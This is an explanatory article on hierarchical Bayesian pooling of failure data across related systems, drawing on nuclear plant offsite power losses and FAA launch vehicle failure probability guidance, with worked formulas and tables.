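# Estimating rare failure rates by pooling data across related systems: hierarchical Bayesian methods and their use for AI

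## Why analysts pool failure data, and what pooling assumes

Hierarchical Bayesian methods estimate how often a system fails by combining its own record with the records of related systems. Engineers use them when failures are serious and so rare that no single system has failed often enough for its own record to give a reliable estimate. The failure rate is the number of failures expected per unit of exposure, such as a year, a flight, a task or a demand (one occasion on which the equipment has to work). Exposure is the amount of operation during which a failure could have occurred and someone would have recorded it. Nuclear safety analysts have used these methods for more than forty years. AI developers and regulators now face the same problem, with systems whose worst failures have happened once or never.

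A nuclear example shows why a system's own record is not enough. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, list 23 sources of data on nuclear plants losing offsite power, the electricity that a plant draws from the grid. One source covers 26.32 years of operation without a single loss. Failures divided by exposure gives a rate of zero, which is not believable, because grids do fail. But what is the rate, if it isn't zero? Here is how likely a clean record of that length would be under four different true rates:

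| True rate | Chance of no loss in 26.32 years |
|---|---|
| One loss per 10 years | 7.2% |
| One per 100 years | 76.9% |
| One per 1,000 years | 97.4% |
| One per 10,000 years | 99.7% |

The clean record is evidence against a rate of one loss every ten years. It barely helps in choosing between the other three, since all of them would usually produce a clean record over the same period. With no failures, the usual 95% upper limit on a rate is about three divided by the exposure, which here is about one loss every nine years. To lower that limit to one per thousand years, the plant would have to run for about 3,000 years without a loss.

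### Counts, exposure and Bayes' theorem

The percentages in the table come from the Poisson model, the standard description of events scattered over time. If the rate is λ per year and the exposure is t years, the chance of seeing exactly x failures is

P(x) = e^(−λt) (λt)^x / x!

If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of no failures in time t is e^(−λt). A plant with a rate of 0.1 failures per year will have two failures in 20 years on average, but has a 13.5% chance of having none.

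Some equipment sits idle until somebody needs it, and then years are the wrong unit. An emergency generator fails, or doesn't, each time an operator tries to start it. For such cases analysts use the binomial model, in which each of n demands fails with the same probability p:

P(x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] p^x (1 − p)^(n − x)

Under a binomial model, a generator that fails on 1% of demands has a 13.4% chance of starting 200 times in a row. A Poisson model with two expected failures gives almost the same probability, and the two models nearly agree whenever failures are rare and demands are many. Both assume that the failure rate stays constant and that one failure does not change the chance of another. *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment*, a review of methods in the field, cautions that neither model is valid in its usual form when the rate changes over time.

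Both formulas give the probability of a record when the rate is known. An analyst usually has the record and needs to infer the rate, which Bayes' theorem makes possible. The prior is a probability distribution over the system's rate before seeing its data. Suppose an analyst considers only two rates for the clean plant, one loss per ten years and one per hundred, and thinks they are equally likely. The likelihood is the probability of the actual record under each rate, here 7.2% for the higher rate and 76.9% for the lower. The posterior is the distribution after seeing the data. The analyst calculates it by multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one. The posterior probability is 8.6% for the higher rate and 91.4% for the lower.

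In that case the data changed the odds substantially. If the two candidates are instead one loss per hundred years and one per thousand, again at even odds, the posterior is 44% for the higher rate and 56% for the lower. Twenty-six years without a loss have barely changed the odds, so the analyst's beliefs about low versus very low rates still come almost entirely from the prior.

The analyst therefore needs a source for the prior, and one option is to ask experts. In the 1970s the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers collected failure rates for nuclear plant components from more than 200 experts and consultants, and then had to work out how to combine the figures. The other option is to look at what has happened to comparable systems, which are called the comparison group.

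### No pooling, complete pooling, partial pooling

Kelly and Atwood's 23 sources together had 29 losses of offsite power in about 332 years of exposure. An analyst can do one of three things with those numbers.

Without pooling, analysts estimate each source's rate from its own record alone, so eight of the 23 sources get a rate of zero. A source with one loss in 3.9 years gets 0.25 per year and ranks as slightly worse than one with five losses in 21.5 years, which gets 0.23, but that difference is too uncertain to act on.

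Complete pooling goes to the other extreme and treats every plant as having the same rate, 29 divided by 332, or about 0.087 per year. At that rate, the expected number of losses at the clean plant is 2.3 and the chance of having none is one in ten, so its record is unremarkable among 23 sources. Martz and Waller (1978), in *An Exploratory Comparison of Methods for Combining Failure-Rate Data*, pointed out that the usual Bayesian interval around a single common rate narrows towards zero width as data accumulate. This is wrong if the plants' rates differ, because the rates would still be spread out even if unlimited data revealed each one exactly. An analyst who used the narrow interval to forecast the next plant's rate would be badly overconfident.

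With partial pooling, the analyst estimates each system's rate from both its own data and the group's, so the estimate falls between the system's raw rate and the group's average. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. It is stronger for systems with less exposure, so the estimate for the source with one loss in 3.9 years moves a long way, while the estimate for the one with 21.5 years of data moves less. Shrinkage also depends on the between-system spread, which is how much the true failure rates differ across the group. (Nuclear analysts call the distribution of those true rates the population variability curve.) Partial pooling comes close to complete pooling when the systems hardly differ, and leaves each estimate close to the system's raw rate when they differ enormously. In the gamma-Poisson model, the estimate is an exact weighted average of the raw rate and the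 group's average.

Nobody observes the spread directly, because raw rates also differ through luck. Martz and Waller separated the two with a standard identity:

variance of the estimated rates = variance of the true rates + average statistical error variance within each source

An analyst can calculate the observed variance on the left-hand side from the estimates, work out the error term from the amount of data behind each estimate, and subtract. With few sources, the subtraction sometimes gives a negative variance, which is impossible. In that case, Martz and Waller used the whole observed variance instead, a choice they called arbitrary. They then compared thirteen pooling methods on simulated data. Simple averages did well enough with only a few sources, and methods with more model structure did better with fifteen or more. This limits pooling in general, because estimating how much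 systems differ requires data from a fair number of them.

A plot can sometimes give a good idea of how much systems differ. Kelly and Atwood drew a 95% interval for each of the 23 offsite power sources. Most of the intervals overlapped, so they inferred that the sources did not differ much. When they did the same for failure data on digital instrumentation and control equipment, many of the intervals did not overlap, so an overall average would describe hardly any of the items.

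### Exchangeability

Partial pooling lets one plant's failures affect the estimate for another. Analysts usually justify this by judging the plants' failure rates to be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, they have no information about which plants have the higher rates. An analyst can test this judgement by imagining that the plants' names are shuffled. If the analyst would still make all the same bets about the rates, the rates are exchangeable. *Hierarchical Models*, a chapter of online statistics notes, formally defines the parameters θ₁, …, θ_J as exchangeable if their joint distribution does not depend on the indexes.

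Exchangeability is a much weaker claim than saying the systems are alike, though people often confuse the two. An analyst may be certain that some plants lose power a hundred times as often as others and still judge the rates exchangeable, as long as the analyst cannot tell in advance which plants those are. Suppose that three of the 23 plants are on an unreliable stretch of the grid. While the analyst knows only that there are three, the rates are exchangeable. Once a colleague identifies the three, the rates are no longer exchangeable, even though nothing at any plant has changed. Two analysts who know different things can therefore reasonably disagree about exchangeability for the same group.

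The less an analyst finds out about the systems, the easier it is to assert that they are exchangeable. Reviewers of a pooled estimate should therefore ask what the analyst knew about the systems and what else they could have learned from an afternoon's reading.

The probabilist Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930 that if a sequence of quantities is exchangeable and could in principle go on forever, it behaves as though each quantity were an independent draw from one common, unknown distribution. A hierarchical model uses this structure by treating each system's failure rate as a draw from a population of rates. The data on all the systems help to estimate the distribution of that population, which then serves as the prior for each system's rate. The analyst also needs a hyperprior, a distribution over the parameters of the population distribution. De Finetti's result holds only approximately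 for a small, closed group of systems.

What should the analyst do once the list of badly connected plants has arrived? Throwing out the three plants would waste data, and ignoring the list would mean pretending not to know something. The better course is to put the difference into the model as a covariate, a recorded characteristic that helps to predict the rate:

log λᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + uᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 for a plant on the unreliable stretch and 0 for the rest, b is how much worse that stretch is, and uᵢ is whatever else makes plant i better or worse than expected. Only the uᵢ now have to be exchangeable. Age, design and operator can be added to the model in the same way. Gelman and Hill, in *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models*, give the example of pupils' test scores, where each school's parameters depend on characteristics such as the wealth of its neighbourhood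 and whether the school is public or private.

However, rare failures provide too little data to estimate the effects of many covariates. Twenty-nine losses are enough to estimate one or two coefficients, but hardly ten. Some differences also occur together. If a single operator runs every plant of the newest design, modelling cannot separate the design's effect from the operator's. The analyst then has to judge whether this overlap matters, and should state that judgment openly.

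### Where the method came from

Insurers used partial pooling long before anyone spoke of hierarchical models. In the 1910s, American actuaries setting premiums for workers' compensation had to decide how much weight to give a small employer's own accident record relative to the average for its trade. Under their method, which they called credibility theory, the employer's rate was Z times its own experience plus (1 − Z) times the trade's, with Z rising towards 1 as the employer's record grew.

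Statisticians reached shrinkage by a different route, through a result that surprised them. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein published a method for estimating several averages at once. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) describes the estimator as having a uniformly lower mean squared error than the ordinary sample mean. For three or more normally distributed quantities, pulling the separate averages together lowers the expected total error whatever the true values are, even if the quantities are unrelated. Efron and Morris applied the idea to disease prevalence and, more famously, to baseball, using the first 45 at-bats of 18 players in 1970 to predict their averages for the rest of the season.

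Stein's result concerns total error across the group, but a safety argument is usually about one system. If that system is much worse than its peers, shrinkage makes it look safer than it is, even when total error is low. Exchangeability partly addresses this problem. If nothing distinguishes the system in advance and all systems have equal exposure, then by symmetry an expected gain for the group is also an expected gain for that system. If something does distinguish it, this argument fails, and the model has to use covariates to account for the difference.

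In nuclear risk assessment, the usual starting point is Kaplan's *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data* (1983). Kaplan used Bayes' theorem twice, first to build a generic distribution for a type of machine and then to specialise it to a particular machine. Kelly and Atwood call the procedure a "first cousin" of modern hierarchical analysis and think it was probably the risk assessment community's earliest effort of this kind, although Martz had discussed a related method for pooling failure rates in 1975. Analysts used Kaplan's version in risk assessments for a number of US utilities, partly because it replaced each continuous distribution with a set of discrete values, which turned difficult integrals into sums.

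Limited computing power held back the full hierarchical version for years. According to *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment*, an earlier survey by Siu and Kelly treated hierarchical models only briefly because of the limits of software and computers at the time. It concentrated instead on Kaplan's method and an approximation called empirical Bayes. Free programs such as WinBUGS removed this obstacle by approximating the integrals with random sampling, and by 2008 Kelly and Atwood were describing the hierarchical approach as gaining in popularity.

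## Defining the failure and choosing which systems to compare

Software such as WinBUGS will fit a hierarchical model to any table of failures and exposures, even a carelessly assembled one. Before fitting the model, an analyst has to define a failure, count the occasions when one could have happened, score each past event, and choose which systems to compare. In the rocket example below, one of these choices changes the answer by a factor of four.

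Rockets are a good example because the US regulator has had to write down its choices. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and needs to know how likely a rocket is to endanger people on the ground, even if that rocket has never flown. Under section 450.131 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Safety Requirements*), the estimate for a vehicle with fewer than two flights must account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once the vehicle has flown twice, the estimate must also account for its own flights in a statistically valid way. In March 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that all launch and re-entry licensing would come under the part of the code that contains this rule.

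The regulation does not define "similar circumstances". The FAA explains the term most fully in *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft circular numbered 450.131-1. The agency invited comments on the draft until 24 September in a notice dated 25 August 2025, *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure*. In April 2026 the circular was still not on the agency's list of issued guidance, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, so its details may change. Even a final version would be voluntary, and operators could propose other methods.

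### What counts as a failure, and out of how many attempts

Under the regulation, a failure occurs when a vehicle does not complete a phase of normal flight, or when an anomaly could bring a stage or its debris down outside the normal trajectory envelope, on that mission or a future one of similar capability.

The FAA's definition of failure differs from a customer's. If a satellite reaches orbit but never switches on, the customer has lost the mission, but the FAA does not count a failure because every object followed its expected path and the public was never in danger. The FAA does count a failure when a rocket underperforms badly and still reaches orbit only because its payload was light. The customer is happy, but with a heavier payload the same fault could have dropped the rocket outside the hazard area.

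Analysts in other fields can copy the principle of defining failure by the harm they want to estimate. Including potential harm also produces more events to count, which helps when failures are rare, but someone has to judge whether each extra event could have caused harm in different circumstances.

Exposure needs an equally exact definition. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) counts a flight from liftoff. According to the guide, the agency first considered counting from engine ignition, but crews sometimes shut the engines down on the pad as planned, and a planned shutdown is not a failed flight. Counting from liftoff excludes a rocket that blows up on the pad without moving. Under the guide, analysts should account for such accidents in the risk analysis but keep them out of the flight history, where they would add a failure without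 adding a flight.

Exposure can also differ between parts of the same flight. In one of the draft circular's examples, nine rockets begin their first-stage burn and four fail. Of the five that reach the second stage, two fail, so the second stage's failure probability is 40%. The chance that a rocket still on the pad will be lost during its second stage is lower, two in nine or about 22%, because it has to survive the first stage to get there. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who compares the 40% from one vehicle with the 22% from another will find a difference even if the two vehicles have identical records.

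### Scoring events that were half a failure

Some events are not clearly successes or failures. The FAA draft describes a reusable booster that lands and is then lost to a fuel leak. The leak could have destroyed the booster during either of two earlier burns, but didn't. The draft lets the operator score each of those burns as half a failure and half a success.

A half is a convention. Nobody has measured the chance that such a leak destroys a booster in mid-burn, and it might be 5% or 80%. Yet the convention matters a great deal when the record is otherwise clean, as a small calculation shows. The draft suggests a standard starting point called the Jeffreys prior, which amounts to adding half a failure and half a success to the record. With r failures and s successes, the estimated failure probability is then

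(r + 0.5) / (r + s + 1)

Twenty flights without a failure give an estimated failure rate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%. If the operator rescores a leak on one of those flights as half a failure, the estimate doubles to 1/21, or 4.8%.

The best protection against biased scoring is to write the rules before looking at the events. The FAA asks operators to define their rules for collecting and classifying data, apply them after every flight, and identify any exceptions. If a failure doesn't fit the rules, the operator may have to change them, but a reviewer can see the change. An analyst who scores events case by case, knowing which result would get the licence, can arrive at a low failure rate without lying.

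### When an upgraded system stops being the same system

A launch vehicle's own record is the most relevant evidence about it, as long as the vehicle has not changed too much. Rockets change constantly, so the FAA distinguishes ordinary evolution, which leaves the record intact, from significant upgrades, which make earlier flights less relevant or irrelevant. Its examples of significant upgrades are the changes from Falcon 1 to Falcon 9 v1.0, from v1.0 to v1.1, and from the Atlas I and II to the Atlas V.

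The draft lists a new or heavily upgraded stage as a significant change. Such a stage can have a different size or structural design, a different type of propulsion or control system, much higher performance, or new material in a safety-critical part such as a heat shield. A change of developer also counts, as does a vehicle that combines previously flown stages for the first time. Redesigning a joint or refining a guidance algorithm does not count.

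Repairs after an accident usually don't restart a vehicle's record either, even when the operator has found and fixed the fault. Nearly every failure leads to a repair, so if each repair restarted the record, hardly any vehicle would have a failure on record. An operator with good evidence that a fix works can argue for giving the old flights less weight.

### Which other systems are similar

The FAA groups its similarity criteria into three families. One covers the vehicle itself: its propellants, boosters, control system, heat shielding, technological maturity and history. History includes its number of past flights, because first flights fail more often than later ones and the most heavily reused hardware may start to wear out.

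Another family is the developer's approach to reliability. Some companies fly early and learn from failures, which the draft calls "fail fast, fail forward". Their first flights fail more often than those of developers who try to remove weaknesses before launch. The last family is the organisation, including its safety programme, staff turnover and experience. Only relevant experience counts, so experience with amateur rockets does not make someone an experienced builder of orbital ones.

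Outsiders can see a rocket's engines but rarely how rigorously another company tests them. The FAA therefore points operators to indirect evidence, such as the standards the vehicle had to meet or the value of the payloads customers entrusted to it. A customer with a costly satellite has presumably investigated the rocket before choosing it. These proxies are reasonable, but an analyst should label them as such.

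One of the draft's criteria is more questionable because it counts a vehicle's record twice. The FAA says that operators should treat a vehicle with many past failures as more similar to others with high failure rates. The operator then uses the vehicle's record both to choose the group and to combine with the group's data. For a vehicle with a bad record, the error at least leans towards caution. But a vehicle with two lucky flights would be grouped with reliable rockets, which lowers its estimated failure rate further.

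The comparison group need not be the same for every part of the system. For a winged re-entry vehicle, the FAA would allow data from capsules for the phases with the highest loads but exclude them for the glide. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, go further and estimate a vehicle's failure probability from the failure records of its parts. They count failures on the first two flights of new vehicles from experienced American developers, for example 2 among 203 first-stage liquid engines and 3 among 148 upper-stage ones. For an imaginary rocket with five liquid engines and two solid motors, they get a failure probability of 13%, which is higher than the 10% average across all the vehicles because the rocket has more parts than most.

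Their approach can provide a comparison group for a design unlike anything that has flown, but it assumes that each part will behave in the new rocket as similar parts did in the old ones. The FAA's caution about familiar stages that have never flown together applies to this assumption.

Each added criterion makes the systems in a group more similar but leaves fewer of them. The FAA's 2005 guide listed five factors, including the developer's country and the team's experience, but said that splitting the data by all five might be impractical. It had data on only 29 launches of new vehicles, and five yes-or-no factors would divide those into 32 groups, leaving some empty. The guide ended up using only developer experience. Developers without a previous successful launch had failed in 8 of 11 launches, and experienced developers in 5 of 18. An FAA proposal from 2000 had avoided the problem by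 assigning every vehicle a failure probability of 31% for its first 15 flights.

### How much the choice of group decides

The draft circular includes a dataset covering the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators, with 19 failures in 67 flights. The FAA splits these flights into three subgroups, labelled high, medium and low, based on whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the vehicle had a brand-new engine.

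Suppose a company has flown its new rocket twice, successfully both times, and needs to estimate the probability that the third flight will fail. The table shows the estimate for each possible comparison group, calculated by applying the Jeffreys prior to the group and then adding the company's two successes.

| Comparison group | Failures in flights | Estimate before the rocket flies | Estimate after two successes |
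|---|---|---|---|
| All new operators | 19 in 67 | 29% | 28% |
| "High" subgroup | 10 in 14 | 70% | 62% |
| "Medium" subgroup | 4 in 27 | 16% | 15% |
| "Low" subgroup | 5 in 26 | 20% | 19% |

For the "high" subgroup, for example, the last column is (10 + 0.5) divided by (14 + 2 + 1), which is 10.5/17.

The choice of subgroup affects the estimate much more than the rocket's own flights do. Two successes lower the estimate by about one percentage point in three of the four rows and by eight points in the other. Moving the rocket from the "high" subgroup to the "medium" one lowers it by 47 points, from 62% to 15%. The company would need another 53 successes in a row to lower it that much by flying.

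This arithmetic somewhat exaggerates the group's influence because it uses complete pooling within each group. Partial pooling could give the rocket's own record more weight, but the rocket has only two flights, so the estimate would still depend mostly on the group under any sensible model.

The company applying for the licence also proposes the comparison group. Even in good faith, it may judge the criteria that give 15% to be the most relevant. A reviewer should therefore ask for the estimate under every grouping that a reasonable person might have chosen. If the decision is the same under all of them, the reviewer doesn't need to settle which systems are most similar.

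### Testing whether a criterion matters

A criterion for dividing flights into subgroups should have a reason behind it. The FAA notes that there is no logical reason to separate a rocket's 4th, 8th, 12th and 16th flights from the rest. The agency also wants evidence that the criterion makes a difference. In its draft, it suggests plotting the probability distribution for each subgroup's failure rate and checking how much the curves overlap. It asks operators to set a numerical threshold for the overlap but doesn't propose one.

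In the new-operator data, the "high" subgroup had a much higher failure rate than the rest. If all 67 flights had shared the same failure probability, the chance of finding ten or more of the 19 failures in 14 flights chosen before seeing the results would be about one in 5,000. That figure doesn't apply if the analyst tried dozens of ways of splitting the data, because one of them is likely to look impressive by luck. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many splits the analyst tried.

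The "medium" and "low" curves overlap heavily, and the FAA concludes that the two subgroups are not distinct enough to be separate categories. The overlap is a fair reason not to split them, but very weak evidence that they have the same failure rate. The "low" subgroup's raw rate is four points higher than the "medium" subgroup's, with a 95% interval from about 16 points lower to 25 points higher.

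The underlying problem is low power, meaning that the test is unlikely to detect a real difference. Suppose the true failure probabilities in the two subgroups of rockets were 15% and 30%. With 27 flights in one subgroup and 26 in the other, a standard test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the FAA would need around 120 flights in each subgroup.

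Nuclear analysts faced this problem decades ago, when they wanted to know whether pumps from different manufacturers belonged in the same dataset. Shultis, Eckhoff and colleagues studied it by simulation for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Analysis of Failure Rate Data with Compound Models* (1982). They generated failure counts for groups of ten components, each running for 10,000 hours. Within each group, they drew every component's failure rate at random from a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities. The reference group had 5 to 12.5 failures on average, depending on the settings. They then changed the average failure rate in a second group and recorded how often a likelihood ratio test, at the usual 5% significance level, detected the difference between the two groups.

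The second group's average rate had to be about 2.5 to 5 times the first group's before the test detected the difference half the time. The test did worst when rates varied most within each group, because that variation makes a difference between the groups harder to detect. These figures are slightly pessimistic, since software limitations forced Shultis and colleagues to use a stricter threshold than the test required. Even so, the test could miss a threefold difference in reliability between two manufacturers more than half the time.

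A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not justify pooling. An analyst who claims that two groups are similar should report the largest difference consistent with the data and explain why a difference of that size would be tolerable. If it would not be tolerable, the analyst has to support the claim with engineering knowledge, because the counts are not enough to establish it.

Partial pooling helps here because it avoids an all-or-nothing decision. *A hierarchical model for estimating the early reliability of complex systems* (Johnson, Moosman and Cotter, 2005) takes this approach, using a "quality" index to treat experienced and inexperienced manufacturers separately within a single analysis. The statistician Valen Johnson, one of the paper's authors, was also an outside reviewer of the FAA's 2005 guide.

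Analysts can also be tempted to discard data because of a test result. If one system has failed far more often than the rest, it may not belong in the group, or it may be the best evidence available of how bad such systems can get. Shultis and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted way to handle such outliers. Analysts might mention them, give them less weight or drop them. Dropping the worst performer always makes the remaining systems look safer, so an analyst who does this should have a reason that does not depend on the failure count, such as a different design, and should report the estimate with and without that system.

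### Re-examining the choice when failures arrive

A comparison group that seemed sensible before a vehicle's first launch may prove to be a poor choice after a few flights. The FAA lets operators drop the data from similar vehicles once their own vehicle has a significant flight history and is demonstrably different. It also says that the predicted failure probability should not normally be lower than the vehicle's own failure frequency. This limits how far shrinkage can lower the estimate for a vehicle that keeps failing.

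For the period in between, the draft has a simple alarm. After a failure, the operator counts the flights since the previous one, N, and takes the failure probability P that the method had predicted for the latest flight. The method needs another look if

N < 1 / (1.5 × P)

In the FAA's example, a two-stage rocket has first-stage failures on flights 3 and 40 and a second-stage failure on flight 10. The method had predicted a 5% chance of first-stage failure on flight 40, so the threshold is 13.3 flights. The actual gap between first-stage failures was 37 flights. For the whole vehicle, the predicted chance of failure was 8%, the threshold is 8.3 flights, and the gap was 30. Both gaps exceed their thresholds, so no re-examination is needed.

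If the predicted 5% were exactly right and flights were independent, the next failure would still come within 13 flights, and set off the alarm, about 49% of the time. If the true probability were twice the prediction, this would happen about 75% of the time. The alarm is therefore sensitive, but an operator learns little from it about whether the method is wrong. That is tolerable because the FAA intends it only as a checkpoint, and the operator may respond by revising the similarity criteria, adjusting the weights or making no change. A more serious gap is that the rule compares two failures, so it cannot operate early in a vehicle's life, before the second failure has happened.

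### When contributors count differently

Even a well-chosen group of systems will mislead if the data sources don't count the same things. For example, two American studies estimated how often experienced developers' new launch vehicles fail. The FAA's 2005 guide found 5 failures in 18 launches (28%), while Cross and Vesely of NASA found 15 in 151 (10%).

Both sets of figures cover the early flights of new rockets from experienced developers, starting in 1980, but their definitions and data differ. The FAA counted a developer as experienced if it had produced at least one vehicle with a failure probability of 33% or less, while Cross and Vesely required five successful launches. The FAA used worldwide data up to 2002, while Cross and Vesely used data on American vehicles up to 2017. Cross and Vesely also counted any loss of a mission as a failure, whether or not it threatened the public.

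The biggest difference is probably in how the two studies defined a new rocket. Cross and Vesely counted a rocket as new if it had a new engine, a different upper stage or a different set of strap-on boosters, so the Atlas V alone appears nine times in their data. The FAA's guide suggests that an analyst might treat configurations with the same core booster as one vehicle. A familiar rocket with an extra booster is likely to fly well, so a dataset with many such rockets will have a low failure rate. Pooling the two studies would therefore average failure rates based on different definitions of a new rocket. For the broader group of all orbital launches, *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) puts the failure rate at just above 5%.

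Under-reporting is more harmful than uneven definitions because it can't be detected from the data. If a developer has a true failure rate of λ but records only a fraction q of its failures, its records will look the same as those of a developer that has a rate of qλ and records every failure. More data from the same source will make the analyst more confident in qλ, which is too low.

Suppose two developers each make 200 flights and each have 20 anomalies. One records all 20, and the other records 8. The difference would be significant at the 5% level in a standard test, and would count as evidence of between-system spread in a hierarchical model. The honest developer would look two and a half times as dangerous as the other. If both know that a regulator will use the figures, the honest one has a reason to record anomalies less thoroughly.

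Rockets are less exposed to this problem than most technologies because explosions are hard to hide, but outsiders may not hear about smaller anomalies. The FAA expects operators to know far more about their own flights than about anyone else's, and it allows them to score the two sets differently. An operator may therefore count half-failures on its own vehicle that it would not have heard about on a rival's. The comparison group will then look too safe, and an estimate that relies on it will be too low.

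Sometimes the regulator cannot check the records. The draft refers operators to a paper containing SpaceX's database of launch history, with a footnote saying that the FAA cannot verify the accuracy of an external source. For the 2005 guide, the agency and the US Air Force had an outside team validate the database of launch outcomes. The draft gives a flight less weight when little is public about how similar it was. This makes the estimate depend less on doubtful records, but it does not correct a bias that all the records share.

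Accident lists from news reports tend to err in the other direction. Journalists cover failures but not the thousands of uneventful hours, so the list gives a number of failures without the exposure needed to calculate a rate. If an analyst guesses the exposure, the resulting failure rate is also a guess.

The most dependable approach is to count only events that every contributor would have noticed and recorded, such as the loss of a vehicle, even though this leaves fewer events. The analyst can then repeat the calculation with the more detailed records from contributors whose reporting has been audited. If the two results disagree, the analyst should find out how each contributor collected its data before fitting a more complex model.

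## Fitting the model: from counts to a rate for each system

After choosing the comparison group and scoring its events, the analyst has a number of failures x and an exposure t for each system. To estimate each system's rate, the analyst describes how the true rates vary across the group, then combines that description with the system's own data. The gamma-Poisson model is the usual choice for failures over time, partly because its main formula can be worked out by hand.

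### Deriving the estimate

The Poisson part of the model gives the probability of x failures in time t when the system's rate is λ. The gamma part describes the population from which the systems' rates come. Its density is

p(λ) = β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) / Γ(α)

where α sets the shape, β sets the scale and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability one. Statisticians call β the rate parameter, which is confusing here because β is not a failure rate and its unit is years. The average failure rate in the population is α/β and the variance is α/β². The standard deviation divided by the average is 1/√α, so a small α means that the systems differ a lot.

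Suppose for now that the analyst knows α and β. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior for one system is proportional to the gamma density times the Poisson probability of its record. Leaving out every factor that does not contain λ, the product is

λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) × λ^x e^(−λt) = λ^(α+x−1) e^(−(β+t)λ)

The right-hand side has the form of another gamma distribution, with α + x in place of α and β + t in place of β. The average of that distribution is the system's estimated rate:

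estimated rate = (α + x) / (β + t)

So the group counts for as much as α failures in β years of operation, and the system's own record adds x failures in t years. The same formula can be written as a weighted average of the group's average and the system's raw rate:

(α + x) / (β + t) = [β / (β + t)] × (α/β) + [t / (β + t)] × (x/t)

The weight on the system's own record, t/(β + t), is the Z in the credibility formula that insurance actuaries use. It is 50% when the system has β years of exposure and 90% when it has 9β years.

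It may seem odd that β alone decides the weight, but β equals the population's average rate divided by its variance. If m is the average and V is the variance, then

t / (β + t) = V / (V + m/t)

Here m/t is the variance that chance alone would produce in the raw rate of an average system over t years. The weight is therefore the share of the variance in raw rates that comes from real differences between systems. Martz and Waller split the variance in the same way with their variance identity.

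### The 23 offsite power sources

In practice the analyst has to estimate α and β from the group's data. Averaging the Poisson probability over the gamma distribution gives the chance that a system drawn at random from the population will have x failures in t years:

P(x) = [Γ(α + x) / (Γ(α) x!)] × [β / (β + t)]^α × [t / (β + t)]^x

This is the negative binomial distribution. It no longer contains the individual rates, so the only unknowns are α and β. The analyst calculates P(x) for every system, multiplies the results and searches for the α and β that make the product largest.

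Kelly and Atwood found best-fitting values of α = 2.1 and β = 23 years for the 23 sources of data on losses of offsite power. These give an average rate of 2.1/23, or 0.091 losses per year, with a standard deviation of 0.063. The average is slightly above the 0.087 from complete pooling because the fit gives sources with short records more weight than their share of the total years.

The table shows the formula's results for three of the sources. Each interval comes from that source's gamma posterior, with α and β fixed at their best-fitting values.

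| Losses and exposure | Raw rate per year | Weight on own record | Pooled estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 26.32 years | 0 | 53% | 0.043 | 0.008–0.10 |
| 5 in 21.5 years | 0.23 | 48% | 0.16 | 0.075–0.27 |
| 1 in 3.944 years | 0.25 | 15% | 0.12 | 0.032–0.24 |

For the source with five losses, for example, the estimate is (2.1 + 5)/(23 + 21.5), or 7.1/44.5.

The estimate for the source with less than four years of data moves the most, 85% of the way from its raw rate to the group's average. Its high raw rate is based on a single loss. A source with an exactly average rate would have about a 30% chance of at least one loss in that time, so the record is weak evidence of a bad grid connection. The estimate for the source with five losses in 21.5 years stays well above the average. An average source would have only about a 5% chance of five or more losses in that time.

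Pooling also changes the ranking. The source with five losses has the fifth-highest raw rate of the 23, behind four sources with one or three losses and shorter records, but it has the highest pooled estimate. The eight sources without any losses no longer tie at zero. Their estimates range from 0.043 per year for the one with 26 years of exposure to 0.063 for the one with ten.

### Failures per demand

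For equipment that has to work on demand, the beta distribution takes the place of the gamma. It covers values between 0 and 1, as a probability requires, and its density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). If a system fails x times in n demands, its posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + x and b + n − x, and the estimated failure probability is

(a + x) / (a + b + n)

The group now has as much influence on the estimate as *a* failures in *a* + *b* demands, and the weight on the system's own record is *n*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Setting *a* and *b* to one half gives the Jeffreys formula that the FAA suggests for rockets.

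Suppose fitting the model to a group of emergency generators gives a = 2 and b = 198, an average failure probability of 1%. A generator that has started on all 200 attempts gets an estimate of 2/400, or 0.5%. One that has failed 3 times in 50 attempts has a raw rate of 6% but an estimate of 5/250, or 2%, because 50 attempts give its raw rate a weight of only one fifth.

### Using one fitted population or averaging over many

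In empirical Bayes, the analyst estimates α and β from the data and then treats the estimates as exact. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Empirical Bayes Analysis as Implemented in RADS is Described Below*, which documents the laboratory's reliability software, calls this the simplest approach. For beta-binomial models, the software also applies Kass and Steffey's correction for uncertainty in the fitted parameters.

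The method is quick, but the search for the best α and β can be unreliable. According to *Fitting of failure rate data to gamma poisson distribution*, the algorithms now in use for the gamma-Poisson model give inconsistent answers. The paper proposes calculating the parameters directly from the mean and variance of the counts instead.

Empirical Bayes has more trouble when failures are very rare. If no system in the group has ever failed, the best-fitting population is one in which every rate is zero, so the analyst again concludes that failure is impossible. *Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2003) points out that one well-known version, Vaurio's, cannot handle such a group, or a group of only two plants. It also objects that most empirical Bayes methods use the data on the plant of interest twice, once to fit the population and again to update it. This double use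 matters little with 23 sources but could matter a lot with four, because the plant would supply a good part of its own comparison group.

The full hierarchical model keeps the uncertainty about α and β. The analyst gives them a hyperprior, updates it with the whole group's data, and averages each system's estimate over all the plausible pairs of values:

p(λᵢ | data) = ∫∫ p(λᵢ | xᵢ, tᵢ, α, β) p(α, β | data) dα dβ

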